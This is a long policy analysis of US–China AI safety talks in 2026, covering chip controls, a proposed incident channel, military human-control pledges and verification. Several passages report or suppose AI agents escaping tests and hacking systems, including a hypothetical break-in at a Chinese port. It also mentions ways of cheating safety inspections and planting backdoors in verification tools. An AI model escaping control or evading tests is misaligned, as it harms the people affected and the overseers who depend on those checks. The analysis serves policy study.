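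Taiwan caused the suspensions of both the climate talks and the military channels, and the chip controls hardly affected either. Washington issued its first broad controls in October 2022, while the climate talks were still suspended. The following month Xi and Biden met in Bali and agreed to resume the talks, although the controls remained. *Are U.S.-China Talks Accomplishing Anything?* (2024) reports that by 8 May 2024, less than a week before the Geneva meeting, officials were again discussing greenhouse gases and the energy transition. The military channels took longer, and Biden and Xi agreed to restore them in November 2023. KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) quotes Sarah Beran, then the top China official on the National Security Council, who says the Americans floated ideas for restoring the channels in Track 2 meetings before negotiating officially.

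The arms control suspension was also selective. Four months after it began, Xi accepted the statement on AI and nuclear weapons, which is itself close to an arms control measure. McGuire attributes part of China's reluctance about arms control to its military strategists' belief that great powers use such agreements to protect their advantages. Some of these strategists think Soviet concessions to the United States contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. McGuire expects Beijing to see limits on AI in the same way.

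Cooperation against drugs is a closer parallel to chips because it involved an export control. In 2020 Washington put a forensic science institute belonging to China's police ministry on the Entity List over abuses in Xinjiang. Beijing said the listing hindered work against fentanyl. In November 2023 the United States removed the institute from the list, and China resumed the cooperation. China had made its cooperation conditional on the removal and got what it wanted, but access for one police laboratory was a far smaller concession than access to advanced chips would be.

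American planners should therefore take the possibility of suspension seriously, but a crisis over Taiwan looks more likely than another chip rule to end AI talks. China also has stronger ways to answer chip rules than suspending a safety dialogue. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, told The Korea Times that Chinese officials would respond to new controls with wider limits on rare earth exports, which hurt American manufacturers directly.

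Shortly before the September 2026 summit, Xiao wrote that official talks would go better if governments avoided new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. She didn't ask Washington to remove existing controls, and she was writing as a scholar, so her advice isn't an official condition.

Even this request could restrict Washington more than it seems to. If officials met every three months and the United States issued no new controls for six weeks before each meeting, it would be unable to issue them for nearly half the year. An administration that discovered a new smuggling route might have to leave it open until after the next meeting. A fixed rule about timing, with an exception for enforcing existing controls, would address most of Xiao's concern while restricting Washington less.

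### Keeping chips off the table

The Biden administration went to Geneva intending to discuss safety and leave the controls alone. The main reason is that China would also suffer if terrorists used AI to make a biological weapon or criminals used it to attack hospitals, so Washington shouldn't have to offer concessions in return for China's help. Also, if Beijing received chips for agreeing to report accidents, it would have a reason to withhold agreement to the next safety measure until Washington made another offer.

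RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) extends the approach from chips to knowledge, drawing on the history of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union because an accidental Soviet launch would have endangered Americans too. Sharing was easier because American and Soviet experts had already dealt with each other. The lack of such a history with China and Pakistan impeded US cooperation with them.

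RAND warns that many AI safety techniques can also make AI more capable. Developers use human ratings to train models to behave well, but the same method can train a model to follow Communist Party ideology. A test of how well a model carries out cyberattacks can be used to train a model to carry them out better. Research into how models work internally has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which are especially useful to developers short of chips. RAND therefore prefers that cooperation start with subjects like risk management and incident reporting. It adds that Americans could learn from China about incident reporting, which all three of China's AI regulations at the time required in some form.

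These subjects may be too limited for the danger, because leaving out everything useful to a competitor would also leave out much of what would make Chinese models safer. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told ChinaTalk that Chinese laboratories test for frontier risks far less thoroughly than American ones. He wants Washington to help improve that testing by sharing fairly general information about methods, though he accepts that this carries the risk RAND describes.

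China can still raise US chip export controls in safety talks even if Washington refuses to negotiate over them, as the Geneva talks showed. China has repeatedly accepted modest cooperation without any easing of those controls, so excluding them from negotiations is a reasonable way to arrange contact points and incident reports. But excluding them gives China little reason to accept anything that slows its developers.

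### Trading looser controls for a safety pact

The journalist Sebastian Mallaby explained why he would consider such a trade in an interview quoted by Domino Theory. He called the export controls "an act of aggression" and argued that they had not stopped China from creating powerful AI. He concluded that Washington shouldn't treat them as non-negotiable.

Washington has already traded H20 and H200 sales for magnets and money, without getting safety commitments for either chip, so American officials can't easily say that trading chips for safety is wrong in principle. Offering such a trade would also weaken China's charge that the US is trying to contain it, because an American government that cared only about staying ahead would be unlikely to give up part of its lead for Chinese safety tests.

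But trading chips for safety promises would be hard to do evenly, because the United States can't take chips back once they arrive in China, whereas China could stop honouring its promise within a year. More chips would also let Chinese developers train more powerful models, which the pact would then have to make safe. McGuire thinks nobody could verify such an agreement.

Rented computing power would suit a trade better than shipped chips. A data centre in Malaysia can cut off a Chinese customer in a day, so Washington could license access for six months and renew it only if the customer had met agreed testing rules. American officials could use the November 2026 rule requiring licences for large rentals in this way, although they did not write it for that purpose.

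It is also unclear how much Beijing would concede on AI safety in exchange for US technology. Gewirtz points out that Chinese regulators have stopped companies from buying Nvidia chips they want, for fear of giving Washington leverage. The Korea Times reports that Beijing has allowed a few companies to buy limited numbers of H200s. The same article cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that Chinese suppliers will take nearly 80% of China's AI server market in 2026, while the foreign share falls from 34% to 21%. China would probably concede more for chipmaking machines or Nvidia's newest chips, but these are what Washington least wants to sell. If China waits, it may get better chips without conceding anything. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump suggested China could buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced.

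The Chinese would doubt the bargain too. Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese observers expect Congress or a later president to undermine any agreement, even after China has made real concessions. In autumn 2026 the Senate's annual defence bill included a measure to make Japan and the Netherlands align more closely with American limits on chipmaking equipment, so a president who promised to ease those limits might not have been able to do so. A first trade would have to be small enough that its failure would not do either government much harm.

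### Talking while tightening

McGuire's proposal combines a dialogue limited to safety with much tighter controls. Washington has moved some way in this direction, agreeing to AI talks in September 2026 and restricting rented computing power in November, though it still licenses the H200. The approach appeals because the United States can both reduce the risk of a misunderstanding through talks and slow China's progress through controls. China's past conduct suggests that it will often keep talking despite the controls.

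US technology controls damage China's trust more than they reduce its attendance at safety talks. According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese policy analysts argue that when Washington tightens controls and describes the competition as zero-sum, Beijing can't tell whether an American safety proposal is meant to protect both countries or to constrain China. They also fear that joint testing could become a way to collect intelligence on Chinese companies. Each new restriction makes that fear more reasonable, because it suggests that Washington would use what it learned about a Chinese model's weaknesses to decide what to restrict next.

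This matters a great deal for inspections or shared testing but little for a hotline, which requires neither government to reveal much. Holding talks while tightening technology restrictions may therefore produce regular meetings and simple agreements but make more intrusive agreements harder to reach. McGuire would answer that China won't accept intrusive agreements under present conditions anyway, and there is no evidence from AI talks to prove him wrong.

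The choice of forum could also tie safety to trade. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two governments held their September AI talks under their economic and trade consultation mechanism. The same senior officials negotiate tariffs and minerals there, so either side could easily make a safety measure part of a wider bargain, even if neither had planned to.

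### Wanting chips and fearing AI

A government can fear a danger and still want something in return for helping to reduce it. The Chinese protests at Geneva therefore don't prove that Beijing doesn't care about AI risk, although some Americans think they do.

Suppose China could sign a pact limiting its most powerful models. In made-up units, say the lower risk of catastrophe is worth 6 to China and the harm to its AI industry is 8. Signing would leave China worse off by 2, so it would refuse even though it cared about the risk. If Washington also offered chips worth 3, China would gain 1 and should sign. A government that didn't care about the risk would weigh only the harm to its industry against the value of the chips, so it would refuse to keep the pact unless the chips were worth more than 8.

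Both governments would ask for chips, and both would probably start by asking for more than they needed, so the request is weak evidence about whether the concern is real. The amount a government settles for is better evidence, provided that others can check whether it keeps its word. Without checks, the indifferent government could take chips worth 3, ignore the limits and gain from the deal.

China bargained in much this way over the ozone layer. It stayed out of the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which restricted ozone-destroying chemicals, until richer countries agreed in 1990 to create a fund to help developing countries switch to substitutes. China joined the following year. Although it had held out for money, it later closed its legal production of the main chemicals, known as CFCs, ahead of the deadline. But scientists then traced new emissions of one banned CFC to eastern China, where factories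 had apparently been making it illegally, so outside monitoring was still necessary after China had been paid and had mostly complied.

If China's wish for chips proved that its concern about safety was false, America's refusal to sell them would prove the same about American concern. The US government insists on keeping its chip controls while it talks about safety, and it gains from them commercially and militarily.

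Better evidence against China's sincerity would be a refusal to take steps that protect its own people and require it to give up almost nothing, such as warning the United States about an AI-driven attack spreading through hospitals in both countries. If the United States relaxed the controls in return for a specific safety measure, and China then asked for more chips without carrying out that measure, that would also be evidence against its sincerity.

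## Whether official talks have survived new restrictions

American and Chinese officials resumed talks about AI risk in 2026, in the same months that both countries took new measures against each other's AI products. The measures have not ended the talks, but the talks have settled few details. By early December, neither government appeared to have published an account of the exchange planned for late November.

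### From the nuclear statement to the halt of 2025

When Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already made this commitment in 2022, so only China's commitment was new. Concordia AI credits the Geneva talks six months earlier with producing the statement.

The commitment is narrow. It doesn't limit AI in two parts of a nuclear command system, the sensors that detect incoming missiles and the software that separates real attacks from false alarms. A president with a few minutes to respond to an AI system's alarm would still make the decision, but might have little information beyond the system's output. Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University whom Concordia AI cites, thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command is unrealistic. He would prefer that the two governments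 agree on detailed red lines and bring in Britain, France and Russia.

The statement is also weak evidence that either government fears AI. Neither had shown any wish to let a machine launch its missiles, so they gave up almost nothing by making the promise, and they set up no way to check compliance.

Official talks on AI then stopped until 2026. There is little sign that a restriction caused the halt. Biden tightened the chip controls soon after the Lima meeting, but his term was ending anyway, and the Trump administration at first did not want a safety dialogue. The two governments still talked about other issues, and Trump and Xi reached an understanding on trade when they met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, but they did not revive the AI talks there.

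### What reopened the channel

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced afterwards that he and Xi had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Bessent ranked the coming talks on "AI protocols" among the three most important results of the visit, alongside trade and investment.

One likely reason for the change is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that became known that spring for its ability to find and exploit flaws in software. A model like this could give a small criminal group hacking skills that only a few states used to have. According to Concordia AI, Bessent said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. On the first day of Trump's visit, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading Chinese foreign policy think tank, published an essay that used Mythos as an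 example of how fast AI was advancing. The essay warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological, financial and other trouble. Neither government has said that it agreed to talk because of Mythos, but people on both sides were worried about this kind of model at the time.

The narrowing gap between American and Chinese models may be another reason, although observers disagree about its effect. Berkowitz reads the agreement that followed in September as an acknowledgement that China had become serious competition. By contrast, Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, thinks Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead gives him more leeway to approve the discussions, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

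Both could be partly right. If Chinese developers are only months behind, one of them may soon build a model as good at hacking as Mythos and publish its weights. Washington would need Beijing's help to prevent that. If the US still has a lead, Trump could more easily ask for this help without looking weak.

Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks of the summit, or by mid-July, but China never confirmed that timetable, and they began about 18 weeks after the summit. In early September Xiao complained that Beijing had not publicly set out an agenda or objectives, which left the United States to shape most of the discussion.

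### The September talks and the incident channel

The first talks took place on Sunday 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, and Bessent led the American side with Trump's trade representative, Jamieson Greer. Bessent told reporters the meeting had focused on trade issues and AI, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). The Chinese report, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), is mostly about trade and has one sentence on AI, at the end.

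*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Americans used these talks to propose an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. The officials seem to have left most of the details for later. Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state television, quoted someone involved in the negotiations for China as saying that time had been very short and that the two governments would take up specific questions in November. The financial news site Wallstreetcn carried the article as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What China and the US will discuss in November's AI dialogue").

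Trump and Xi approved the plan in Washington a few days later. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are almost identical. Both governments say they established a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange to come by or in November, and agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents.

Such a channel could keep a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. Suppose an American company's AI agents escape from a test and break into the computers of a Chinese port. Chinese engineers see a skilled intrusion from American servers, and officials in Beijing have to decide whether to retaliate. An American official could call them, explain that a test had gone wrong, and tell them which addresses to block. The researcher Christopher LaRoche raised this kind of case in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists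 because it is unclear how either government would now assure the other that it had not ordered an attack. The case is plausible because OpenAI's agents have already hacked into an Australian government data portal.

The governments have not said publicly what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked whether the word covers a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line. Bessent later said that each side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. But nobody had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

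A government that reports an accident involving one of its own country's models may embarrass a leading company, reveal what an unreleased model can do, and give the other government a reason for new restrictions. Yuyuan Tantian therefore wanted the two sides to agree on which incidents they must report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens if one of them fails to report. It also wanted them to agree first on what makes a risk "major" and which behaviour counts as serious loss of control.

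These terms are firmer than anything either government has published, but an account linked to state television can't commit Beijing to them. Strict reporting would also probably burden China less than the United States for now, since most publicly known escapes have involved American models.

### The dispute over the name

According to the White House, Trump and Xi agreed in September to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, so the American text refers to an SI dialogue and SI incidents. The Chinese text uses "AI" in both places. Two days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson still referred to an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI", as reported in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Beijing seems willing to let Trump use his term without adopting it.

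The difference would matter if the two governments wrote detailed rules. After an accident with an ordinary AI agent, a government that wanted to stay silent could use the researchers' narrower meaning of the term to claim it had no duty to report, because the agent was not super intelligence. Negotiators could prevent this by defining the term in one sentence.

The two governments would find it harder to agree on what the dialogue is for. Asked whether talks between the two countries would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, Chinese spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China wanted the United Nations to remain the main channel and saw the talks with Washington as one of several pathways. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Yuyuan Tantian had suggested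 that the November exchange should let more countries be heard, which is close to what Kratsios ruled out. For now, both governments can take part in the same dialogue because exchanging views doesn't oblige either to accept the other's aim.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen summit

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations, a non-profit group in New York, that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times reports that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also warned against illusions about the countries' differences.

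The exchange on testing was the most ambitious part of the speech. A hotline can work even if officials know little about each other's models, but a useful discussion of testing has to cover how developers look for dangerous abilities and what they do when they find them. Two weeks later, Gilad Abiri made a related proposal in the Chinese magazine Caixin, arguing in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What the China–US AI dialogue should discuss next") that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system.

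Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to the Chinese account, they promised more cooperation on AI and on drug control, and agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, according to the Chinese foreign ministry, Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, and Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence". The ministry did not mention a specific safety mechanism.

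Bessent gave the American account the next day, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Czech news site Centrum.cz notes in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An algorithm must not decide over life and death") that the Chinese ministry did not mention limits on military systems. Xi may have agreed to what Bessent described, or he may have agreed only to the general principle of human control, which Bessent then applied to military decisions.

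Bessent's wording also changed within the interview. According to a Reuters report on the news site AsiaOne, he first spoke of humans being involved in "any military decisions" and then, much more narrowly, of "major military actions" and a "major military operation". When a drone picks out and attacks a single vehicle, that is a military decision, but few officers would call it a major operation. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander's approval of a whole operation would be enough, or whether a person would have to confirm each strike.

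If both governments put Bessent's broadest version in writing, the Shenzhen understanding would cover much more than the 2024 nuclear statement, but they would also give up more. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its enemies. An army that waits for a person to decide loses some of that speed. Neither government has yet explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

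At the same APEC summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. He called it almost completely good, but said it had some bad elements and "we have to watch it". A channel between two governments is compatible with this statement because it creates no international regulator. A limit on what companies may build would be harder to reconcile with it, even if only Washington and Beijing agreed to the limit. Chan considers any arms control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

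The table separates what both governments have confirmed from what only one has announced, and gives the public evidence that each arrangement works.

| Arrangement | Who has confirmed it | Evidence that it operates |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear decisions | Both governments, in November 2024 | Neither has published a way to check |
| US–China AI dialogue | Both governments, in September 2026 | Officials discussed AI in New York on 20 September |
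| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments, in September 2026 | None |
| Exchange of methods for testing models | Bessent, as something he expected | None |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent; China confirms only the general aim of human control | None |
| "Super intelligence" as the shared name | The White House | Chinese official texts say "AI" |

### The restrictions of 2026

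Between the Beijing summit in May and the end of November, each side did things that could have given the other a reason to quit the talks.

| Date in 2026 | Act | What happened to the talks |
|---|---|---|
| June | New limits on foreign access to Anthropic's models | Slow to start: no meeting by mid-July, when Bessent had expected one |
| July–August | Bessent floats sanctions on Chinese AI companies after Moonshot releases Kimi K3 | Still no meeting, but neither side withdrew |
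| By 3 September | A Chinese state database warns of a security flaw in Claude | Went on: the two sides met on 20 September |
| Early September | The FBI and two other US agencies accuse Chinese developers of malicious distillation | Went on: the two sides met within two weeks |
| 16 November | Washington extends chip controls to rented computing power, and Beijing threatens countermeasures | The leaders met three days later; the officials' exchange is uncertain |

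None of these acts visibly stopped the talks. The first two may have slowed them, since both came during the long wait after the Beijing summit. But China had never accepted Bessent's timetable, and its officials may have needed longer to prepare.

The dispute over Kimi K3 began because the model was so close to the American frontier that people in Washington suspected Moonshot of distilling American models. Xiao reports that China's commerce ministry answered the threat of sanctions by accusing the United States of double standards and "AI hegemonism". The China National Vulnerability Database issued the Chinese warning about Claude and said it had found a backdoor, a hidden way into a system. Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude. Xiao worried that a cycle of such acts could undermine the dialogue before it had properly restarted.

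She had also advised both governments to avoid new restrictions immediately before a meeting. Washington issued the distillation advisory just before the New York talks and the chip rule just before the Shenzhen meeting, but both meetings took place. This suggests that timing affects attendance less than she feared. It may still affect how openly officials speak in the meetings, which outsiders can't observe.

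Beijing protested the restrictions throughout. In a video call on 6 November, He Lifeng's side expressed "serious concern" to Bessent and Greer about recent American restrictions, and the two sides agreed to keep using their trade consultation mechanism, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026). After the chip rule, China's commerce ministry threatened to retaliate if the two sides could not resolve the matter.

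But China's first important trade decision after the rule was mild. In December 2024 it had banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chips and weapons, which many people saw as retaliation for Biden's latest chip controls. It later suspended the ban as part of a trade truce. On 24 November 2026, eight days after the new chip rule, it extended the suspension until 27 January, according to Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, pointed out that the extension lasted only two months and that the general licensing rules remained.

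Washington also kept up its pressure after Shenzhen. On 25 November it announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods over excess manufacturing capacity. By 1 December the Treasury had also sanctioned Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*, in which the commerce ministry said the sanctions had no factual basis. Bessent leads the American side of the AI talks as well as the Treasury, which imposed these sanctions and helped draft the chip rule. The administration evidently sees no contradiction between the talks and these measures, but his Chinese counterparts have to wonder whether what they tell him about a company's problems could be used to sanction it.

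### The exchange due in November

It is unclear whether the next round of the AI dialogue took place. In September, Bessent said that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI risks, according to Phoenix TV. On 8 October, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Spokesperson Mao Ning referred the question to the responsible department, Wallstreetcn reported.

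The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News then reported, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("The China–US AI dialogue takes the stage"), that the two sides had confirmed a meeting for the 27th and that their teams had held several rounds of online and in-person preparation on the agenda and participants. On the 24th, five days after Trump and Xi had met, Caixin still described the dialogue as due in November, so the Shenzhen summit probably did not count as the dialogue.

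Neither government seems to have publicly reported that officials met on the 27th. This is only weak evidence that the meeting didn't happen, because the commerce ministry took six days to announce the first session of the Board of Trade, a body that negotiates tariff cuts (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Early December may have been too soon for a report on the AI talks. If there were still no report by the two presidents' next expected meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, a postponement would become much more likely.

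### Why the talks continued

Shared fear of AI could explain why the two governments kept talking, but so could trade. Their trade truce lasts until 10 January 2027, and they are negotiating tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports in each direction. The same officials handle AI and trade, so ending talks on one could endanger talks on the other. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that China needs to stop the spiral of export controls and should hold off on restricting rare earths again. A government in that position would attend AI talks even if it thought the subject unimportant.

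The relationship between the two presidents is another explanation. Xi welcomed Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to Ng. Trump said they would never have a problem as long as both were in charge. Beijing also has a strategic reason to stay close to Trump himself, because Chinese officials think divisions within his administration are producing the new controls.

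Military contacts also continued, which is more consistent with a general decision to keep channels open than with a fear of AI. The two armed forces discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and held maritime safety talks in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, just after the chip rule, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). China had suspended several military channels in 2022, when relations were much worse.

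Trade and rapport explain less well why the AI talks started. Trump and Xi had both when they met in Busan in October 2025 and reached their trade understanding, but they did not open an AI dialogue then. By May 2026, models had become much better at hacking, Chinese developers had moved closer to the frontier, and officials and scholars in both countries were discussing how criminals might use such systems. The change in the technology is a plausible reason for the new dialogue, but comparing two summits can't rule out others, such as Bessent's own interest in the subject.

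Continuing to talk is still weak evidence of concern about AI safety. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 of 100 concerned governments would keep attending AI talks after a new restriction, and that 80 of 100 indifferent ones would do the same to protect a trade truce. An observer who started at 50% should raise the estimate that a government is concerned only to about 53%. Staying would be strong evidence only if indifferent governments were much more likely to leave than this example assumes.

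The end of the truce could provide a better test. If the two governments let it lapse in January and raised tariffs, but their officials still met to discuss AI incidents, trade could hardly be the reason for the meetings. If the AI talks stopped as well, that would suggest they had depended on the truce, though even a frightened government might suspend them for a while in anger. Political pressure may also grow in January, when a new Democratic-controlled Congress takes office. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects the Democrats to push for stricter chip controls.

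A real accident would reveal more than either. If an American or Chinese model escaped control and its government used the channel to warn the other government before anyone had traced the damage, the government giving the warning would be accepting embarrassment and perhaps new restrictions to limit the harm.

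## How safety commitments could be made credible without trust

A government that doesn't trust its rival can still rely on the rival's promise if the rival would lose by breaking it. The rival could be harmed by its own AI, for example if it stops testing its models and suffers an accident that the tests would have prevented. It could also face retaliation if the other government discovers the breach. Advocates of US–China cooperation mostly rely on the first risk, because breaches of an AI agreement would be hard to discover.

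### Cooperation from self-interest

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". He thinks binding agreements are probably out of reach for now, but says each government should reduce the risks of its own models for its own security, whatever the other does. Their officials would meet to exchange test methods and warnings of new threats, and to learn what precautions the other country takes. Otherwise, he argues, leaders will assume the other side has abandoned safety to win the race.

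Sheehan thinks a detailed discussion of a risk often makes clear whether the other side has worked on it. He doesn't expect Americans to believe a Chinese official who says that Beijing takes the risk "very seriously". But an American could ask how Chinese testers measure whether a model helps a beginner make a pathogen. A vague answer would suggest that nobody had run the test. A good answer would show competence, but it wouldn't show that Beijing would hold back a model that failed.

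Scott Singer, also at the Carnegie Endowment, would limit the talks to extreme risks. His *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) argues that the talks have a better chance than in 2024 because Chinese researchers now test for such risks themselves. He cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who said that Shanghai AI Laboratory got results similar to Anthropic's. Sheehan and Singer both reject trading chips for safety. Sheehan argues that safety takes sustained effort, which a government won't make if it sees the work as a concession to a rival.

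Xiao proposes a wider agenda. She considers misuse by terrorists and criminals the most promising subject for early cooperation. She wants a joint technical group on AI malfunctions to meet regularly and compare testing, incident reporting and release practices. She also proposes discussing effects on society, such as harm to children and lost jobs, which she expects to be the least sensitive subject. But an agreement on children's use of chatbots would reveal almost nothing about whether either government would restrain a dangerous model.

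Beijing could have selfish reasons to take part, even without goodwill towards the United States. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) points out that a rogue AI that caused nationwide chaos could threaten the Communist Party's rule. The think tank suspects that the Party worries more about an American company rushing out an unsafe model than about Chinese developers. If that guess is right, Beijing should want to know what safeguards American companies use.

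*America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay by Christina Knight and Singer reposted on QOSHE, describes how China changed its rules on gene editing. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had secretly edited. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment. China punished He, outlawed unauthorised editing of this kind and, at least on paper, brought many of its rules into line with those in Europe and North America. However, edited babies gave China no advantage over the United States, so it gave up little, whereas restraint in AI could mean giving up much more.

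The main objection to cooperation based on self-interest is that it produces only talk. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes that officials exchange practices rather than negotiate. Its model is the 2024 nuclear statement, in which each president affirmed human control for his own reasons and the two sides negotiated only the timing and context. That example supports the objection, since neither government had to change what it did. Sheehan accepts that his approach might be insufficient. It would do little about the problem Bessent raised in September 2026, when he said the United States couldn't pause AI development "because the Chinese won't pause".

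Whether self-interest is enough depends on how much a government would gain by breaking its promise. It should keep the promise if:

benefit to itself of keeping the promise + (chance of detection × penalty) > gain from breaking it

Suppose, in made-up units, that testing AI models for help with biological weapons is worth 5 to a government and skipping the tests is worth 3. The government should run the tests even if nobody is watching. Now suppose it has promised a long pause in development. Keeping the promise is also worth 5, but secretly continuing is worth 10, minus a penalty of 10 if the government is caught. It should then keep the promise only if the chance of detection is above 50%.

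Sheehan's approach therefore suits testing much better than a pause. A pause would need inspections and a penalty that the other government isn't already imposing. Washington withholds its best chips from China regardless of what China does about safety, so it has fewer penalties left to threaten.

### The inspection problem

"White-box" access lets inspectors examine a model from the inside and can include its weights, code and training data. With "black-box" access, inspectors can only give the model tasks and study what it does.

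White-box access can reveal a great deal about a model's dangers, but an inspector could also copy the weights and run the system, learn from the code and data how to build the next one, or report weaknesses to an intelligence agency. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese experts who worry about these risks would probably see a demand for deep access as crossing a red line. American companies that guard their weights against theft have the same reason to refuse.

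Black-box tests protect these secrets but are easier to cheat. A company could give inspectors a safer version of its model, or change the model after the test. Inspectors might miss a dangerous ability because they never found the right prompt. They might also never see the most dangerous system. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were in an internal test, so inspecting only the models that OpenAI sold might not have prevented the attack. Even if inspectors found a danger, they couldn't make a foreign company fix it.

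China's open models partly avoid the problem. American testers can download the weights and examine them without Beijing's permission. Chinese testers can't do the same with the leading American models, and MacCarthy and Schonander report that Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. China can fairly say that its companies already allow more inspection. But published weights don't reveal the training data or the models a company keeps for its own use.

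Inspectors may be able to verify a safety commitment without seeing everything. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, compare AI verification with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly over their territory. The aircraft could carry only certified sensors of an agreed resolution, and the observed country could check them before the flight. AI inspectors might similarly confirm that a data centre had done no more than an agreed amount of computing, without learning what the model could do. Agreed limits don't guarantee that an arrangement will last, however. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

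Random visits could make cheating risky without giving inspectors constant access. Suppose a government hides a forbidden training run in one of 20 declared data centres. Inspectors who visit five at random have a 25% chance of choosing the right one. If the run stays in the same place, the chance rises to about 58% after three rounds of visits, which would be enough to protect the pause in the earlier example. But this assumes that inspectors would recognise the run and that the government has declared all its data centres.

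### What rivals can safely share

Bucknall and colleagues assessed whether cooperating with a rival on four areas of technical safety work could advance dangerous AI abilities in general, help the rival catch up, expose secrets or create an opportunity for sabotage. They relied on technical knowledge and past cases rather than experiments. They concluded that verification research and shared protocols would be easier to work on together than evaluations or shared infrastructure, such as software and computing power.

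Agreeing on protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, mostly means writing down what both sides already know. Much verification research wouldn't improve AI models, because it is meant to check claims about them. However, a partner could hide a backdoor in a jointly developed verification tool and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying people who find flaws.

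Infrastructure is riskier because a partner could use shared computing power to train a harmful system. Evaluations are risky because developers can improve a model with the same techniques testers use to measure the most it can do. For example, telling a language model to "think step by step" helps testers find its limits, but it has also greatly improved performance on many tasks.

Some of the areas where sharing is safest are still immature. Bucknall and colleagues say that methods for verifying how computing power is used are at an early stage. None of these researchers lists a Chinese affiliation, and a Chinese team might have been more worried about foreign inspectors in data centres.

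In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues looked for subjects on which the two countries already agree. In April 2024 they collected 44 government and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country told its own people. They read the documents line by line in the original languages, labelled 430 passages by risk and type of governance, and rated the overlap between the countries as strong, moderate or weak.

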